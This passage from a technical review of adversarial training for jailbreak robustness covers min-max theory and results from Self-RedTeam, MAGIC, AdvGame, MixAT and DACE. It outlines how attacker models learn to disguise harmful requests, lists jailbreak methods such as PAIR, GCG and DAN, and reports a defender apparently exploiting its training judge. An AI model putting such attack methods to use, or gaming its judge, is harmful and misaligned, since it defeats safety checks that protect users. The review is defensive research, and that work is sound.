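and steps in the direction $-v$. The shortest average satisfies $v\cdot g_i\ge\|v\|^2$ for every $i$, because otherwise moving some weight towards $g_i$ would make it shorter still. A small step of $-\eta v$ therefore lowers every tied loss by at least about $\eta\|v\|^2$. In the example with two weights, the method gives $g_1$ a weight of ¼ and $g_2$ a weight of ¾, so that $v=(0,1)$. For the loss $ta$ at $t=0$, the gradients run from −1 to 1, their shortest average is 0, and the defender stays where it is.

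The method needs $M$ attacks per example instead of one, and $M$ gradients that are each as large as the model, but it still considers only a few of the possible combinations of tied attacks. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text classifiers with three attacks per example and eight examples per batch. There are $3^8=6{,}561$ ways to pick one attack for each example, and this version combines the gradients of three of these.

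On CIFAR-10 photographs, Latorre and colleagues found that networks became robust faster early in training with DDi, provided they had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs. For ordinary networks, with ReLU units and batch normalisation, training on a single PGD attack still gave better results, a finding they say current theory can't explain.

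Raina and colleagues at first saw a very large gain on text. The table shows the share of film reviews that a classifier still labelled correctly under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters.

| Training method | Accuracy as first measured | Accuracy after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.1% | not applied |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| PGD on embeddings, normalised gradients | 67.0% | 25.7% |
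| DDi, three attack steps | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| DDi, seven attack steps | 44.5% | 30.9% |

The apparent gain came from an implementation detail in DDi, which rescales each gradient to a fixed length and so made the classifier almost 100% confident in every answer. DeepWordBug looks for edits that slightly lower the model's confidence, so it had nothing to guide its search. Raina and colleagues divided the model's raw scores by a constant, which restores sensible confidence levels without changing any predicted label. Attacks found on the adjusted model therefore also fool the original.

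Some of the improvement may be real. With five attack steps each, DDi kept 32.9% accuracy after calibration and PGD kept 25.7%, although the reported spread for DDi was 6.3 points.

### When the search misses the worst attack

Danskin's theorem requires the worst attack, and no search over prompts is guaranteed to find it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search is inexact, but notes that training seems to work anyway. Mądry and colleagues propose applying the theorem to a smaller set of attacks, within which the attack found is the worst. If no other attack in that set ties with it, the gradient step reduces the loss on the failure that the search found, but it may not reduce the loss on failures outside the set.

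For convex losses, a nearly worst attack is almost as good as the worst one. Suppose that the attack's loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and let $g$ be its gradient. Then

$$\varphi(\theta')\ \ge\ L(\theta',a)\ \ge\ L(\theta,a)+g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\ \ge\ \varphi(\theta)-\varepsilon+g\cdot(\theta'-\theta),$$

so a step against $g$ still moves towards any setting whose worst-case loss is lower by more than $\varepsilon$. But for jailbreaks, developers don't know $\varepsilon$. A search that finds nothing may have missed an attack that works nearly every time.

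A poor search can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example where the wrong attack produces a gradient of zero. Something similar happens when the search ends on prompts that a language model already refuses almost every time. Take the model that answers with probability $1/(1+e^\theta)$. At $\theta=10$, the loss and its slope are both about 0.000045 in size, so further training on that prompt hardly changes the weights. The training loss is as low as it would be for a robust model, even if some other prompt gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

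According to Raina and colleagues, searching for text attacks at every training step takes too much computation, so developers use shortcuts. Some developers attack the embeddings, where gradients are available, but the result may not resemble any attack a person could type. The most common shortcut is to attack the original model once and add the successful attacks to the training data. When Raina and colleagues did this with DeepWordBug, accuracy under that attack rose from 20.1% to 37.4%. Under three attacks that replace whole words, it rose by only 3 to 6 points. Because the attack set was fixed before training began, the model was trained to resist the old attacks, without any search for its new weaknesses.

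### Keeping the attacker's search stable

A gradient search can also fail because its steps are too long for the curvature of the loss. Mumcu and Yilmaz address this for agents whose observations an attacker perturbs. They bound the curvature along the attacker's path by

$$K\ =\ \lambda\gamma^2+C,$$

where $\lambda$ limits the curvature of the loss in the agent's actions, $\gamma$ limits how strongly the actions respond to changes along the path, and $C$ limits the curvature of the agent's network itself. If the attacker's step size is at most $1/K$, no step lowers the loss that the attacker is trying to raise. With $\lambda=1$ and $C=5$ as an illustration, reducing $\gamma$ from 10 to 2 reduces $K$ from 105 to 9 and permits steps more than eleven times as long.

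Earlier methods limited an agent's sensitivity in every direction, which also slows its response to harmless changes. Mumcu and Yilmaz limit sensitivity only along the attacker's path, and prove that their limit allows every agent that the general limit allows. But their training penalty measures sensitivity only at the points where the attacker takes a step, while the theorem requires the limit to hold between those points too. They also assume the bound $C$ instead of enforcing it.

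The theorem covers the attacker's search, not the training of the agent's weights. The paper has no experiments, and Raina and colleagues' results suggest that it needs one that tests the trained agent with a different kind of search. This would help show whether training the agent to be insensitive along the attacker's path makes it safer or only removes the signal that particular search uses.

### Maximising a smooth loss instead of errors

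So far the attacker and the defender have used the same loss. In image classification, the goal is a low 0–1 loss, but its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so developers train on a smooth substitute. This is usually cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ when the network gives the correct label probability $p$. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so a defender who pushes it low enough also eliminates errors. But an attacker can raise cross-entropy without causing any errors, as Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*.

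An example with ten labels illustrates their argument. One attack gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Another gives the correct label 0.49 and a single wrong label 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first attack and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the first, even though only the second makes the network choose a wrong label.

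Robey and colleagues also show this happening in a complete classifier. It has two inputs and three labels, whose scores are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The first label is correct for the input $(0,-1)$, which the attacker can move by up to 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy moves it straight up to $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. Moving it diagonally to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the classifier is wrong. The two attacks differ because cross-entropy combines the scores of both wrong labels, while the classifier makes an error if either one scores higher than the correct label.

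This problem does not arise with two labels. Cross-entropy rises as the probability of the correct label falls, so an attack that reaches the maximum cross-entropy causes an error if any attack can. This holds for a filter that either blocks or allows a prompt, whatever its threshold.

The substitution still leaves a guarantee of robustness, although Robey and colleagues conclude that it voids them all. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error for every attack, so its maximum over attacks is an upper bound on the worst-case error. If that maximum is below $\log 2\approx0.69$ on some image, the correct label has a probability above one half under every permitted attack, so none of them can fool the network on that image. However, a high worst-case cross-entropy doesn't imply that any attack succeeds, so reducing it may not prevent an error.

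Their solution is to give the two players different objectives. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for label $j$. The bracket is positive exactly when label $j$ beats the correct one, so a true maximiser causes an error whenever an error is possible. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image. Their algorithm, BETA, searches for one attack per wrong label and keeps the one with the largest margin. With ten labels this takes nine searches instead of one.

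The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under two test attacks. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out data, and "last" is the network at the end of training.

| Training attack | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
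| BETA, 10 steps | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA's clearest benefit is removing most of the late-training decline in robustness, known as robust overfitting. At the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA and 10-step PGD are almost equally robust, so stopping PGD training early gives about the same robustness for less computation. The strongest models that Robey and colleagues evaluated were much larger networks, one of which kept about 70.7% accuracy under attack. BETA was more useful as a test. On each of nine leading models, it came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and it ran about five times as fast on average.

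An attack on a language model can make a similar mistake if it maximises the probability of one particular harmful reply. Suppose prompt A produces that reply 10% of the time and a refusal otherwise, while prompt B produces it 1% of the time but gives some other harmful reply 60% of the time. The attack would choose prompt A and miss the worse failure. Liu and colleagues avoid this by basing the attacker's reward on the judge's verdict on whatever the defender writes. Two years after BETA, Paulus and colleagues abandoned zero-sum rewards for a different reason, which was that attackers could win with gibberish.

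### Why the players can circle

In the methods so far, the attacker searches afresh after every change to the defender. When the attacker is itself a language model, both players usually learn gradually. The loss $ta$ shows what can then go wrong. Let both numbers be unrestricted, so that $(0,0)$ is a saddle point, and let both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

$$t_{k+1}=t_k-\eta a_k,\qquad a_{k+1}=a_k+\eta t_k.$$

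Squaring and adding gives $t_{k+1}^2+a_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(t_k^2+a_k^2)$, so each step takes the pair farther from the saddle point. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$ in 100 steps. The defender always moves to reduce the loss from the current attack, but the attack has changed by the time the defender has moved.

Taking turns helps only a little, because when the attacker responds to the defender's new $t$, the pair circles the saddle point on an ellipse without approaching it or escaping. Extragradient steps, one of several remedies that Cevher lists, do better. Each player first works out where an ordinary step would lead, then moves from the original position using the gradient at that new point. Here each step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, so 100 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ reduce the distance to about 0.61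 of its starting value.

### Averaging play and averaging weights

Even when play circles, its average may approach the equilibrium. The condition is that both players have low regret, meaning that over time neither does much worse than the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose that over $T$ rounds each player's average regret is at most $r$, and let $\bar t$ and $\bar a$ be the averages of their choices. If the loss is linear in each player's choice, the average loss of a fixed $t$ against all the attacks equals its loss against $\bar a$, and the same holds with the players exchanged. The average loss $\bar L$ then satisfies

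$$\max_a L(\bar t,a)-r\ \le\ \bar L\ \le\ \min_t L(t,\bar a)+r.$$

The worst-case loss of $\bar t$ is therefore within $2r$ of the best possible. Roth's proof of the minimax theorem uses the same idea.

Gradient steps have low regret if the choices are bounded and the steps are suitably small. Let $t$ and $a$ stay between −1 and 1, and move any choice that leaves this range back to its end. For any fixed $t$, a step of size $\eta$ satisfies

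$$(t_{k+1}-t)^2\ \le\ (t_k-t)^2-2\eta\,a_k(t_k-t)+\eta^2.$$

Summing this over $T$ rounds bounds the defender's average regret by $2/(\eta T)+\eta/2$, which is $2/\sqrt T$ when $\eta=2/\sqrt T$. The attacker has the same bound, and for the loss $ta$ the two together imply that $|\bar t|+|\bar a|$ is at most $4/\sqrt T$, or 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. If the choices are unbounded and the step size is fixed, the spiral eventually carries the average away from the saddle point too. Starting from $t=1$ and $a=0$ with steps of 0.1, the average is about 0.26 from the saddle point after 100 steps but more than 1.4 away after 1,000.

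In this example, averaging the defender's play is the same as averaging its weight, because the loss is linear in the weight. For neural networks, the two differ. The average of play is a mixture, in which the company keeps the checkpoints from training and draws one at random for each prompt. Averaging the checkpoints' weights produces a new network that was never used in the game and may fail where every checkpoint succeeds, like the average of the two harm detectors.

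The company also can't count on the last checkpoint, which may be anywhere on the circle. The regret bound above relied on the loss being linear. Gradient steps on a neural network's weights have no such bound, because they may get stuck far from weights that would have done much better.

### Local minimax points

If training does settle down, it need not be at a saddle point. Jin and colleagues define a weaker notion, the local minimax point, that respects the order of play. At a local saddle point $(t^*,a^*)$, neither player gains from a small change while the other stands still. At a local minimax point, the attacker is allowed to respond to the defender's change. Formally, for all sufficiently small $\delta$, and for every $t$ and $a$ within $\delta$ of $t^*$ and $a^*$,

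$$L(t^*,a)\ \le\ L(t^*,a^*)\ \le\ \max_{|a'-a^*|\le h(\delta)}L(t,a'),$$

where $h(\delta)$ shrinks to 0 as $\delta$ does. The attacker's response has to be small, but it may be much larger than the defender's change. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, show that under mild continuity assumptions local saddle points are a special type of local minimax point.

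An invented game shows the difference. Let $t$ lie between −1 and 1, let $a$ lie between −2 and 2, and let the loss be

$$L(t,a)\ =\ -2t^2+4ta-a^2.$$

The attacker's best response is $a=2t$, which gives a loss of $2t^2$, so the robust optimum is $t=0$. The pair $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point, because if the defender moves away from $t=0$, the attacker can respond with $a=2t$ and make the loss positive. It isn't a saddle point, because against the fixed attack $a=0$ the loss is $-2t^2$, which the defender can lower by moving $t$ in either direction.

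Whether gradient training finds this point depends on how fast the attacker learns relative to the defender. If both players take small steps of the same size, they spiral away from $(0,0)$, but they converge to it if the attacker's steps are more than twice as large as the defender's. Jin and colleagues prove a general version for twice-differentiable losses. As the attacker's steps become arbitrarily large relative to the defender's, gradient training stably converges to exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases in which the loss has no curvature in some direction the attacker can move. This is a reason to update an attacker model several times for each defender update. Zhang and colleagues warn that gradient methods often fail when degenerate points are allowed.

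The word "local" is a serious limitation for safety. Suppose that $t$ and $a$ have the same ranges as before, but the loss is

$$L(t,a)\ =\ ta+2a^2-a^4.$$

Effective attacks fall into two families, one near $a=1$ and one near $a=-1$, and changing $t$ protects against one family at the expense of the other. The robust optimum is again $t=0$, with a worst-case loss of 1. Suppose training starts at $t=0$ with an attacker that starts at $a=1$ and improves its attack in small steps. The defender lowers $t$ until it reaches −1, and the attack settles near $a=0.84$. Neither player can then gain by a small change, so this is a local saddle point. The loss there is about 0.07, but an attack near $a=-1.1$ would cause a loss of about 2.06, about twice the worst-case loss at the start of training.

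A related game has no point at which training could settle. Cevher presents games that are almost the same as $ta$, such as

$$L(t,a)\ =\ ta+\varepsilon\Big(\frac{a^2}{2}-\frac{a^4}{4}\Big)$$

with a small positive $\varepsilon$ and no limits on either number. Both gradients vanish only at $(0,0)$. With very small steps, the squared distance from that point changes at the rate $2\varepsilon(a^2-a^4)$, which on average is positive close to the point and negative far from it. The players are therefore drawn into a cycle with a radius of about 1.15, from inside and from outside, and stay there. Cevher reports a general result that a large family of training methods can converge with arbitrarily high probability to such sets, which contain no solution of any kind. Ordinary minimisation has no counterpart to them.

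### How hard the search can be

A better algorithm might avoid some of these traps, but every algorithm has limits. Cevher quotes the main results of *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020), which studies smooth losses whose values and gradients cannot change arbitrarily fast. Its min-max points are pairs from which neither player gains by deviating alone, so they are saddle points or local versions of them, not robust optima. The paper proves that deciding whether such a point exists is NP-hard, even if each player's choice may be slightly worse than its best. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem efficiently.

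An approximate local saddle point is a point where no deviation of length up to $\delta$ gains either player more than $\varepsilon$. If the gradient changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance, such a point always exists when $\delta\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\Lambda}$. Over such a short distance, curvature can change the loss by at most $\Lambda\delta^2/2\le\varepsilon$, so it is enough to find a point where gradient steps leave both players in place. Finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, and no algorithm is known that solves either problem efficiently in every case.

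These results concern the hardest losses that fit the assumptions, and the loss of a particular language model may be much easier. The proof of PPAD-hardness also uses constraints that make one player's permitted choices depend on the other's. In adversarial training, the set of permitted prompts doesn't depend on the defender's weights, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

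## What experiments with attacker-defender training of language models show

Theory doesn't guarantee that gradient training will bring an attacker and a defender to an equilibrium, so the case for training them together rests largely on experiments. Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues), the system presented in *MAGIC*, and AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues at Meta) all train both players with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. All three make models much harder to jailbreak, but none of the papers directly tests whether training came close to an equilibrium.

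### One round of the game

In each round, the attacker rewrites a seed request, disguising it if it is harmful and making it look suspicious if it is harmless. The defender answers the rewritten prompt, and the judge's scores determine how each player's weights change.

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender, and each generates private reasoning before its output. Half of the seed prompts go to the defender without rewriting, so it also trains on plain requests.

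*MAGIC* uses separate models for the attacker and defender because, according to the paper, sharing weights forces one network to learn opposing goals. Ordinary chat models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the attacker first learns from 8,800 examples that cover 20 rewriting strategies. The two models then take turns training, 15 steps at a time.

AdvGame also uses two models but updates both at every step. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version and then the better version. For harmful seeds, the best answer is a "deflection", which gives safe, related information instead of a bare refusal. Each model generates text using a running average of its recent weights, and this average is also the final model.

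| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One shared model | Two models | Two models |
| Updates | Both roles together | Alternating | Both models together |
| Judge's output in training | Labels for one response | Labels for one response | Choice between two outputs |
| Source of seeds | WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak |
| Models trained | Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters; Llama 3.1 with 8 billion | Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion; Llama 3.1 with 8 billion | Qwen2.5 with 7 billion; Llama 3.1 with 8 billion |

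### Results on ready-made jailbreaks

All three papers report results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows of the next table give the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response. WildJailbreak, HarmBench and WildGuardTest supply disguised harmful requests, and DAN ("do anything now") is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. The next two rows give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

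| Test | Self-RedTeam, own tests | Self-RedTeam, MAGIC's tests | Self-RedTeam, AdvGame's tests | MAGIC, own tests | AdvGame, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 69.6 → 8.5 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 23.7 | 31.6 → 16.8 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 31.6 → 4.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 25.5 | 38.6 → 22.0 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 38.6 → 1.2 |
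| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 36.3 → 10.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 98.0 | 100 → 98.4 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 100 → 94.4 |
| XSTest, harmless | 94.8 → 96.0 | 94.0 → 90.4 | 82.4 → 82.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 → 34.9 | 33.7 → 34.3 | 29.9 → 28.6 | 33.7 → 33.2 | 29.9 → 27.6 |

MAGIC and AdvGame both do far better than Self-RedTeam, and this model stays almost as useful. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely change under any of the three methods. The table doesn't show which of the two newer systems is safer, because the papers use different judges. Liu and colleagues report a large improvement on DAN from Self-RedTeam, but the other two teams tested the published weights and found almost none.

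Other models lost more helpfulness during safety training. Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 38.1% to 31.0% after training with MAGIC. After training with AdvGame, Llama answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to write many difficult harmless prompts for the defender to train on.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of training method. *MAGIC* reports that training lowers the attack success rate on 320 plain HarmBench requests from 25.0% to 1.9% when judged by Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training. When GPT-4o judges the same requests, the rate falls from 25.6% to 13.4%. The two judges give similar rates for the original model, but their rates for the trained model differ by a factor of seven, as one would expect if the defender had learned to exploit its training judge.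 That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam was trained with a different judge, WildGuard, and its rate also rises, from 4.7% to 19.4%, when GPT-4o replaces Qwen3Guard.

### Does the attacker need to learn?

The attacker is central to the game-theoretic argument, so each team also trained a defender without a learning attacker. AdvGame instead used an attacker that had learned only the required output format. Harmful WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 16.6% of the time against the resulting defender, compared with 8.5% for the full system. On HarmBench the gap was much smaller, at 5.1% compared with 4.7%.

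Two other design choices made a larger difference. When the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them, the WildJailbreak rate rose to 30.8%. When the current weights generated the text instead of a running average of the weights, the rate rose to 49.5%. The average was much safer here. Averaging weights can ruin a neural network, as the two harm detectors showed, but weights from neighbouring training steps are usually close together.

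In Self-RedTeam, training Qwen2.5-7B against a learning attacker instead of on fixed prompts lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 56.6% to 48.9%. It made almost no difference on HarmBench or DAN. The seed prompts used in training also came from WildJailbreak, so the clearest gain was on the test most like the training data.

In MAGIC, training against a learning attacker made the defender less safe on this test. Attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% when the attacker was fixed. However, the defender answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts (96.8%, up from 91.6%) and scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (33.2%, up from 23.5%). The defender probably learns not to refuse everything suspicious because the attacker learns to disguise harmless requests.

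Training both players together also benefits the attacker, whose tactics become more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when both players learned.

### Can the attacker win with gibberish?

Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum attacker can win by provoking gibberish. For harmful requests, their judge's scoring guide puts unreadable text and a direct answer in the same lowest band, 0 to 2 out of 10. If the attacker's reward is the negative of this score, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from real harm.

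They solve this by swapping the criteria. On a harmful request, the defender's reward depends on how well it deflects, and the attacker's reward depends on how fully the defender's response complies. On a harmless request, the defender aims to comply and the attacker aims to make it deflect. The scores below are an illustration for a harmful request.

| Response | Deflection score | Compliance score | Attacker's zero-sum reward | Attacker's swapped reward |
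|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With zero-sum rewards, the attacker earns the same reward in the last two rows, so it will pursue whichever response is easier to provoke. Swapping the rewards makes gibberish its worst outcome. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the players' rewards add up to 10, 9 or 0 depending on the response.

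The objection applies less well to Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, whose judges label responses as harmful or harmless and as refusals or answers. Suppose MAGIC's judge labels gibberish as a harmless answer. On a harmful request, the defender then scores 0.5 for gibberish, 1.5 for a refusal and −1.5 for a harmful answer. Compared with a refusal, the attacker gains three times as much from a harmful answer as from gibberish. On a harmless request, gibberish scores 1.5, as much as a good answer, so the attacker gains nothing from it. These rewards have a different flaw because they don't distinguish useful answers from useless ones.

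Paulus and colleagues predict that zero-sum training won't find a good approximation of the equilibrium in practice. Their ablations don't test this, because none of them restores zero-sum rewards while keeping the rest of the system the same. MAGIC's results count against the prediction, since its rewards are zero-sum apart from a bonus for the attacker's formatting.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues the opposite, that zero-sum rewards stabilise training and prevent degenerate solutions in which both players improve at once. Its system uses one model for both roles, which may explain the disagreement. A shared model can raise its total reward by producing outcomes with a high combined score, such as the safe deflection in the table. Zero-sum rewards remove this incentive because the total is always the same. Two separate models, each trained on its own reward, have less opportunity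 to coordinate on such outcomes.

Self-RedTeam isn't strictly zero-sum either, because it also rewards both players for correct formatting and the attacker for preserving the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues reply that these terms act as constraints, but that holds only if the penalty for breaking one exceeds the reward gained by doing so. In their run with a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that preserved the seed's intent fell to roughly 60%, so the penalty was too small to act as a constraint there. Their argument also doesn't resolve the gibberish objection, which concerns the main payoff rather than the extra terms.

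### What a non-zero-sum equilibrium leaves open

In a non-zero-sum equilibrium, no other attack would give the attacker a larger reward, but another attack might still cause the defender a larger loss. Hypothetically, the attacker might get the largest reward for extracting harmful information, while the defender would lose more from an attack that makes the model produce gibberish.

| | Defender's loss, attack 1 | Defender's loss, attack 2 | Attacker's reward, attack 1 | Attacker's reward, attack 2 |
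|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Defender B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The attacker always prefers attack 1, and defender A is the best response to it, so the equilibrium loss is 0.2. But defender A's worst-case loss is 0.9, and defender B is the robust optimum. If the attacker's reward equalled the defender's loss, defender B and attack 2 would form a saddle point with a value of 0.4.

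Whether this matters depends on who attacks the deployed model. If every real attacker wants harmful information, defender A is the better choice. An attacker who only wants to break the service would choose attack 2, and the equilibrium does not measure how much damage that would do.

Other benefits of zero-sum games disappear too. The defender's loss can differ between equilibria, and reaching an equilibrium no longer guarantees that further training can't reduce the worst-case loss. Low regret for both players no longer implies that their average play is close to an equilibrium. *MAGIC*'s safety theorem still holds, but it requires a best response to every prompt, which is the condition a neural network is least likely to meet.

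### Counting a request as lost if any attack succeeds

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) keeps the min-max formula but doesn't train an attacker model. It first paraphrases a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for a small change to the paraphrase's embeddings that makes a harmful response more likely. The defender learns to respond safely despite both changes. Half of the training batches use paraphrases, and the other half apply the embedding changes to plain requests.

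Combining paraphrases with embedding changes is meant to cover more of the attacks the model will meet, because paraphrases alone cover only certain styles and most embedding changes don't correspond to any text.

To evaluate the result, Dékány and colleagues run a set $A$ of attacks on each of $N$ harmful requests and count a request as lost if any attack succeeds. If $\ell$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the share of lost requests is

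$$\frac1N\sum_{s}\ \max_{a\in A}\ \ell(d,a(s)).$$

This measure has the same form as the min-max objective for a fixed defender, with the maximum inside the average. Because $A$ contains only attacks that someone has run, the measure is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge. Adding an attack to $A$ either raises the measure or leaves it unchanged.

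The table shows how much a single-attack test can miss. It also gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered.

| Model and training | Highest rate for one attack | Lost to at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, paraphrases only | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, embedding changes only | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
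| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B, original | 82.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama3-8B, paraphrases only | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama3-8B, embedding changes only | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

Averaging over attacks would be even more misleading. For Zephyr trained only on paraphrases, the seven attacks have an average success rate of about 22%, but at least one of them succeeds on 77.5% of the requests.

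Training with MixAT makes models much more robust than training with either of its components alone, but it also makes them refuse many harmless requests. A Llama model trained with MixAT refuses 60% of the harmless XSTest requests. Attacks succeeded on only 7.5% of harmful requests to the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, after MixAT training, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

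These figures come from only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 25% runs from about 14% to 40%, even before accounting for differences between training runs.

MixAT also provides evidence for updating attacks during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, the share of lost requests rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama. This effect is clearer than the benefit of a learning attacker in AdvGame, where even the fixed attacker kept writing new prompts. As the model trains, an embedding change tailored to its original gradients probably stops working sooner than a readable prompt that disguises the request.

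### Narrow attackers and forgetful defenders

Even if attacks adapt, they may become repetitive. *Learning to Attack and Defend* found that joint training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used in MAGIC, tends to make attacks less diverse, which could leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a self-play system with three roles, discourages attacks with similar wording, but an attacker can get around this by rephrasing the same trick.

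Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, argue that standard joint training settles into a "shallow equilibrium" that hides how unsafe the defender still is. The attacker keeps using a few successful strategies, and the defender gradually forgets how to resist older ones. To measure forgetting, they take the attacks that worked at an earlier step $t_0$ and calculate

$$F(t_0,t)\ =\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big],$$

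where $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ obtains an unsafe response at step $t$. A positive value means that the defender has become more vulnerable to those attacks since step $t_0$. This resembles the circling in the game with loss $ta$.

DACE divides attacks into 120 types, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. The attacker earns a bonus for using types that have been rare among past successful attacks, with the largest bonus for the rarest type. This encourages the attacker to vary its strategy rather than its wording, but only among the types the developers thought to include.

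For the defender, DACE stores successful attacks and replays them in later rounds. Each stored attack has a count $s$ of successes and a count $f$ of failures, which give an estimated success probability of

$$\hat p\ =\ \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

Each round, the system multiplies both counts by a factor such as 0.9 so that recent results matter more. It deletes an attack once $\hat p$ falls below 0.45 and $s+f$ exceeds 2. Suppose a new attack starts with one success and the system replays it once per round. After one refusal, $\hat p$ is 0.49 and the attack stays. After a second, $\hat p$ is 0.38 and the system deletes the attack. An attack that still works 30% of the time has a 49% chance of failing twice in a row, so even this archive can lose dangerous prompts.

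Yu and colleagues report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks with no loss of general ability. They acknowledge that the attacker's bonus makes the game non-zero-sum. Because of the bonus, the attacker may prefer an unusual attack to a more harmful common one, so the attacker's success rate doesn't measure the defender's worst-case loss.

### Freezing the defender and training a new attacker

A defender that usually beats the attacker it trained against may have learned to stop only that attacker's usual attacks. Like filter A, it may still be vulnerable to a much stronger attack. A better test is to freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker against it.

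For a zero-sum game, a full test would also freeze the attacker and train a new defender. Let $\hat d$ and $\hat a$ be the original pair, and let $d'$ and $a'$ be the new defender and attacker. Then

$$L(\hat d,a')-L(d',\hat a)\ \le\ \max_a L(\hat d,a)-\min_d L(d,\hat a).$$

The right side is zero exactly when the original pair is a saddle point. The test measures the left side, which can be too small because the new players may not find the best responses. A large result therefore shows that training didn't reach an equilibrium, but a small result doesn't prove that it did. In a non-zero-sum game, the test would check how much each new player improves its own reward.

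None of the four studies lists this test among its evaluations, but they run a weaker version of the test, using automated attacks on the frozen defender. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt after each failure, TAP explores several lines of revision at once, and the AutoDAN methods search for readable jailbreaks. GCG searches for a string of tokens, often unreadable, to add to the request. These searches adapt to the defender, but most start from scratch on each request, whereas a trained attacker can learn from thousands of requests.

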